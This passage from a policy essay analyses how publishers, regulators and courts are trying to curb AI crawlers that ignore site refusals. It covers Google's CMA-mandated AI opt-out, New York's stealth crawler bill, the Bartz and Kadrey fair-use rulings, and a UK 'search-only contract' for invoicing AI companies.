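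Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents independent publishers, called the token "window dressing". He noted that the four developers have not promised to avoid Common Crawl or to stop buying pages from third-party scrapers, which is the most serious objection to the token. PPC Land (2026) reports that Common Crawl supplied millions of paywalled articles to AI companies even though publishers had asked for their removal.

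Buying pages from a third party can also be easier than asking permission. Springer says companies can use free credits from services such as Exa and Parallel to get publishers' material quickly, while negotiating a licence takes much longer (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*). The SPUR coalition has responded with a common format for recording when AI systems retrieve, use, cite and show a publisher's work. The coalition has grown to more than 80 members in over 20 countries (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *NYT, AFP and The Economist join SPUR coalition on AI content use*). Its size gives the format some weight, but the format will reveal misuse only if developers and their suppliers agree to keep the records.

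Companies that buy web data could also put pressure on their suppliers. Kessler advises them to ask whether a supplier's crawler reads the token, and whether the supplier can tell them if it fetched a given page for a live answer, an index or a training collection. If large developers required both in their contracts, the shared rule would apply to many scrapers that publishers can't identify.

Bannister still thinks the token is worth using, as "one other arrow to put in your quiver". That seems fair, because the token makes it easier for owners to refuse training and lets the public hold four companies to a clear promise. There can be no evidence yet of how well it works, because none of the four has announced that its support is live.

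### What a penalty adds

In the crawling game, a developer that could replace a site's pages well enough had no reason to deal fairly, however patient it was. With v = 10 and c = 2, this happened once s reached 8. A penalty can still work on such a developer, because its effect doesn't depend on the developer needing the site's pages.

Suppose the developer saves c in each round by returning nothing, and with probability q somebody catches it and makes it pay a penalty F. At s = 8, cheating loses money on average if

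qF > c.

With c = 2, the penalty has to exceed 8 if the developer is caught one time in four, 20 if one time in ten, and 200 if one time in a hundred. Laws that expose crawlers and laws that fine their operators can therefore partly substitute for each other. A regulator can also reduce L, what the site loses by refusing.

### Competition authorities and Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has mainly reduced L. On 3 June 2026 it imposed its first binding conduct requirement on Google. Google must let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and it may not rank them lower in search results for opting out. Google had called the subject complex, because such controls can affect how people find information, in its January reply to the CMA's consultation, *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*.

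Google introduced the opt-out as a setting in Search Console, its free tool for site owners. It planned to test the setting with a few UK sites before offering it worldwide, according to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*. For now, an owner can opt out only a whole domain. PPC Land reports that controls for single pages are due by 3 March 2027.

This is the clearest case so far of outside pressure changing a developer's behavior. Google mentioned its talks with the CMA when it announced the setting, and chose to extend it beyond the country that required it. Website owners can now keep their content out of AI answers in search without giving up ordinary listings.

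Site owners still can't easily tell whether opting out is worthwhile. Google now shows them how often their pages appear in AI answers, but Google launched the opt-out setting without the click data they need to decide (Southern, 2026, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*). A newspaper might learn that it appeared 100,000 times without learning whether this brought 5,000 visits or 50. Once page-level controls are available, a publisher could find out by experiment, for example by withdrawing a random half of its recipes from AI answers and comparing their traffic with the other half's.

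The ban on retaliation is also hard for a site to check, because rankings change all the time for other reasons. The CMA can demand Google's internal records, which no publisher can do outside a lawsuit. But the requirement doesn't address substitutes or oblige Google to pay anyone.

The European Commission could go further. Independent publishers complained to it in June 2025, and in December 2025 it opened a formal investigation into Google's use of publishers' pages for AI. It is examining whether Google takes the material without fair compensation, whether publishers can refuse without giving up their place in search results, and whether Google's access to the content puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage. EU regulatory proceedings were still under way in June 2026, according to PPC Land.

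The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its conduct. Publishers may also have a better legal argument in the EU than Penske Media had in the US. EU law forbids a dominant company to impose unfair trading conditions, so publishers don't have to prove that Google ever agreed to send them visits. But opening a case is not a finding against Google, and such cases often take years, during which a small publisher may run out of money.

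### Laws on disguised crawlers

Regulators and courts can't punish a scraper's operator if they don't know who it is. Some scrapers are disguised as human readers, and others use the name of a well-known crawler. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) describes two bills against these practices.

New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act would make it an offence to use hidden crawlers in a way that burdens a news site or causes it economic harm. A news organisation could ask for a subpoena ordering a service provider to identify the crawler's operator, and could then seek damages and a court order to stop the crawling. Both houses of the state legislature had passed the bill by late June 2026, but the governor had not yet signed it. Publishers support the UK's Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill, but Tobitt thinks it is unlikely to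 become law without the government's backing.

The subpoena is the most promising part of the New York bill because it would raise q. A newspaper that finds a million suspicious requests in its log usually knows only the network addresses they came from, but a subpoena could make the company that rents out those addresses identify its customer. The bill would also raise F by adding damages. It would do little against an operator abroad whose provider is outside the reach of a New York subpoena, and it protects only news sites, so it wouldn't help a hobbyist with the same problem.

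Laws of this kind burden archives and researchers less than a law that made every robots.txt entry binding. Crawler operators can comply with a disclosure rule by giving their crawler's real name and purpose, even if they disagree with the site about access. These laws would also help developers that already identify themselves, which now compete with scrapers that site owners can't recognise well enough to block.

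It is unclear how much hidden scraping a disclosure law would catch. Fastly, a network company, found that bots make up 49% of web traffic and that 99% of bot traffic is unwanted or unverifiable. That category is too broad to help much, because it includes both deliberate impostors and harmless programs that nobody has registered.

### Fair use and a $1.5 billion settlement

US copyright law can impose large penalties, but the first two rulings on training generative AI gave website owners only limited help. Federal judges in San Francisco issued both rulings in June 2025, in cases about books. In each case, the judge considered fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.

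In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use because the model turned them into something very different. He also held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies, so the company could be liable for how it got the books even though training on them was lawful.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but on narrower grounds. He found that the authors had not produced enough evidence that Meta's models hurt the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works. His reasoning could help publishers more than authors, since an AI answer about the news competes with a news article far more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel. But a publisher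 would have to prove the harm, and estimates of lost traffic still vary considerably.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about pirated books, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million titles. This shows that F can be large enough to matter even to a leading developer. But the payment was for using pirate libraries, so it is a weak deterrent to crawling pages that anyone can open. It also covered only books with a registered copyright. The case was so expensive because US law allows high fixed damages, but these are generally available only for registered works, and few bloggers or forum members register what they write.

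Courts may also give little weight to robots.txt. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and IGN, sued OpenAI in April 2025, alleging that the company had kept scraping their pages despite explicit refusals. The judge dismissed the claim that robots.txt is a technical barrier of the kind that copyright law forbids anyone to bypass. The suit's other claims don't depend on that point, but the decision gives site owners another reason to use network blocking, which does stop a crawler and so looks much more like such a barrier.

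*How Publishers Can Protect Content From AI* (Caldero, 2026) counts rulings against Meta in Brazil and Norway among the developments affecting publishers' control over AI use of their pages. A national ruling can have effects in other countries if a developer finds it simpler to change a practice everywhere, as Google did with its search setting, but a developer can also limit the change to the country that demands it.

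### Invoices for scraped articles

Few small sites can afford a copyright case. In June 2026, 31 UK websites tried a cheaper method, the "search-only contract" drawn up by the campaign group Movement for an Open Web. The site adds terms to its conditions of use and links to them from robots.txt. The terms allow search engines to index the site but charge AI companies a typical fee of £500 for each article they use in a generative service. The owner then proceeds as follows:

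1. The owner questions a chatbot about the site's articles and saves the answers as evidence.
2. The owner sends the developer an invoice.
3. If the developer doesn't pay, the owner files a claim online for about £50. Claims under £10,000 go through a simplified process in which people usually represent themselves.
4. If the developer ignores a judgment, the owner can send bailiffs to its UK premises.

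The contract makes it cheaper to enforce a refusal and sets a penalty for ignoring one. Leaving aside the owner's time and other costs, a £500 claim that costs £50 to file is worth filing if the chance of getting paid is above 10%. The group hopes that hundreds of publishers will file at once, since a large company can afford one long lawsuit more easily than many small ones.

The owner of Trusted Reviews, one of the 31, says that AI bots request the site's pages about 200,000 times a day. On one day in August 2025, they made 1.6 million requests and crashed the site, while AI services sent it 603 visitors, or about one for every 2,650 requests.

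A court could still reject such a claim. The group argues that a developer accepts the contract by accessing the site, but a crawler doesn't read terms the way a customer does, and a judge may find that no agreement exists. The evidence is also weaker than the group suggests, because a chatbot that repeats an article may have got it from somewhere else, and the developer may never have visited the site. The £500 fee could cause trouble too. Few single articles can be worth that much to a developer, and English courts can refuse to enforce a charge for breaking a contract if it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

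The group also describes the contract as "risk free" for publishers because the CMA forbids Google to retaliate against them. That requirement protects publishers that use controls over AI features in search. The group interprets a contract with a price in it as such a control, but it is unclear whether the requirement extends that far.

Nobody had tested the contract in court when the sites adopted it. Even if one site won in a county court, the decision would not bind other courts, and the next site would have to argue its case afresh. But a developer that lost several times would have to decide whether fighting each new claim cost more than paying for the articles.
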